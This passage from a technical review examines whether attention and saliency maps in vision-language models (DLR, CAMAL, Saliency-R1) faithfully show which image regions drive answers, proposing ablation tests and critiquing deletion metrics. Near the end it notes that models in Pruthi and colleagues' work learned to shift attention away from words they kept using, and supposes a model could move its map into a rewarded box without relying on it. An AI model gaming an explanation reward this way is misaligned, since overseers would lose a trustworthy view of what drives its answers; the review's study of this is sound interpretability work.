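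None of these studies tested DLR, and its vectors may matter more. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, show that training can change how much a model uses such vectors. They replaced the eight vectors that got the most attention from the answer in LVR, one of the four models Viveiros and colleagues tested, and left everything else fixed. The probability of the correct answer fell by 4 percentage points. After further training that rewarded the vectors for representing the relevant part of the picture, it fell by 11 points in the same test. Replacing the vectors, unlike masking the picture, leaves the direct route intact.

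### Tests that would separate the claims

A tester could check the claim about the region by comparing each attention mask with matched blocks, which are copies of the mask moved away from the object. If the matched blocks lower performance only slightly, the drop under the original mask came from its location rather than its compactness.

Masking by SigLIP's map would show whether DLR's map contains anything specific to DLR. This comparison needs smaller masks than the original test. Accuracy in that test was already at the level of guessing, so two maps of very different quality could both score about 36%. With masks that lower accuracy only to around 60%, the better map could still lower it further. The most useful pictures would be those in which the two maps highlight different places. If masking by DLR's map lowers accuracy more on those pictures, its map describes something that SigLIP's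 map misses. But even this result wouldn't show that the information reached the answer through the module.

The tester has to treat the two routes separately to test the claim about the mechanism. Attention blocking can hide the most-attended regions from the module while the language model keeps all its image tokens. If accuracy falls much more than it does after hiding random regions from the module, DLR relied on what the module collected from the most-attended regions. The reverse test hides those regions from the language model but not from the module. The table shows the expected results in two extreme cases.

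| Intervention | If DLR answers through the module | If the language model uses the picture directly |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the most-attended regions of the picture | Large fall | Large fall |
| Block them only in the module | Large fall | Little change |
| Hide them only from the language model | Little change | Large fall |
| Replace the 32 vectors with those from another picture | Large fall | Little change |

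Only the first row resembles the published test, and its result is the same in both cases. DLR may well fall between the two cases, for example if the module helps with the hardest objects and the language model handles the rest.

Guo and colleagues ran an extreme version of the third intervention on one of their own models. They blanked the whole picture and inserted the extra vectors that the model computed from the intact picture. Accuracy was 84.5% with the picture, 22.8% without it and 27.6% with the inserted vectors, so the vectors recovered about 8% of the lost accuracy. The estimate is imprecise because few examples were suitable for the test.

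The premises complicate the test on DLR. The language model writes them after receiving the picture, so a premise can already contain the answer, and blocking the module would then change nothing. If the language model writes new premises during the altered run, the module also produces new maps. A tester should therefore reuse the original premises and separately analyse the questions in which a premise contains the answer. The vision encoder may also have copied information about the object to neighbouring image features, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues found in other models, so the test would be worth repeating with a wider blocked area.

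### CAMAL and Saliency-R1

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a map and then tested it, as DLR's developers did. *CAMAL* trains image classifiers to keep their Grad-CAM maps, which the paper calls attention, inside outlines of the relevant object. The training objective adds a penalty equal to the average map value outside the outline minus the average value inside it.

They then set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. The area under the deletion curve was 39% smaller for classifiers trained with CAMAL than for those trained to match maps from CLIP, a general model of images and text. The area under the insertion curve was 35.3% larger. But they ranked the pixels using each classifier's own map, so both the map and the model differ in this comparison. CAMAL's training may have made the classifiers depend more on the object, or it may mainly have moved the maps onto it.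 Testing both kinds of classifier on images with the outlined object removed would help to tell which.

The CLIP-guided maps were also a weak baseline. Their average overlap with the outlined objects was between 1.8% and 12.5%, compared with 33.8% to 80.7% for CAMAL, and the main comparison includes no random order. Despite the greater overlap, CAMAL was more accurate in only half of the 18 combinations of classifier and dataset. As with DLR's map bonus on V\* Bench, a map closer to its target didn't reliably come with better answers.

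*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a vision-language model according to how much of its saliency map falls inside a box marking the relevant part of the picture. The map multiplies attention weights by each image token's contribution to the score of the next word, and follows these contributions through the written reasoning to the answer. In a deletion test on 1,000 captioned photographs, this map did better than raw attention and rollout. The test scored the model's log-likelihood for its original response on a scale where 100 is the value with the full picture and 0 is the value with a blank one. Removing the 5% of pixels ranked highest by each method lowered the score to 71.0 with the *Saliency-R1* map, 84.4 with raw attention and 84.8 with rollout.

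However, Gong and colleagues ran this test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before the new training. They judged the trained 7-billion-parameter model by the share of its map inside the boxes, which rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. The boxes come from the dataset in *Visual CoT* (2024) and cover about 13% of a picture on average, so an evenly spread map would score roughly 13%. The trained model's map scores clearly higher, but the training rewarded exactly this share, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. Similar training without the map reward already reached 25.3%.

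The map reward seemed to help the model, which scored 1.5 points higher on average across nine benchmarks than the version without it. But the early deletion result doesn't show whether the map is faithful after training. Pruthi and colleagues' models learned to move their attention away from words they continued to use, and a model could similarly learn to move its map into a box without relying more on what is there. Repeating the deletion test on the trained model, with the human-drawn boxes as a comparison mask, would show whether the map still identifies the parts of the picture that affect the answer.
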